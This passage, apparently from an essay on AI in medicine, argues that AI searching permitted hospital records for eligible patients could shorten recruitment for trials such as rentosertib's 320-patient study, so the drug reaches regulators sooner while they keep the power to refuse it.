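AI might save even more time outside the approval process. It can search hospital records for patients who qualify for a trial, once the hospital has permission to use them that way. If rentosertib's investigators could find their 320 patients in one year instead of two, the drug would reach the regulator a year sooner without anyone giving up the power to refuse it.
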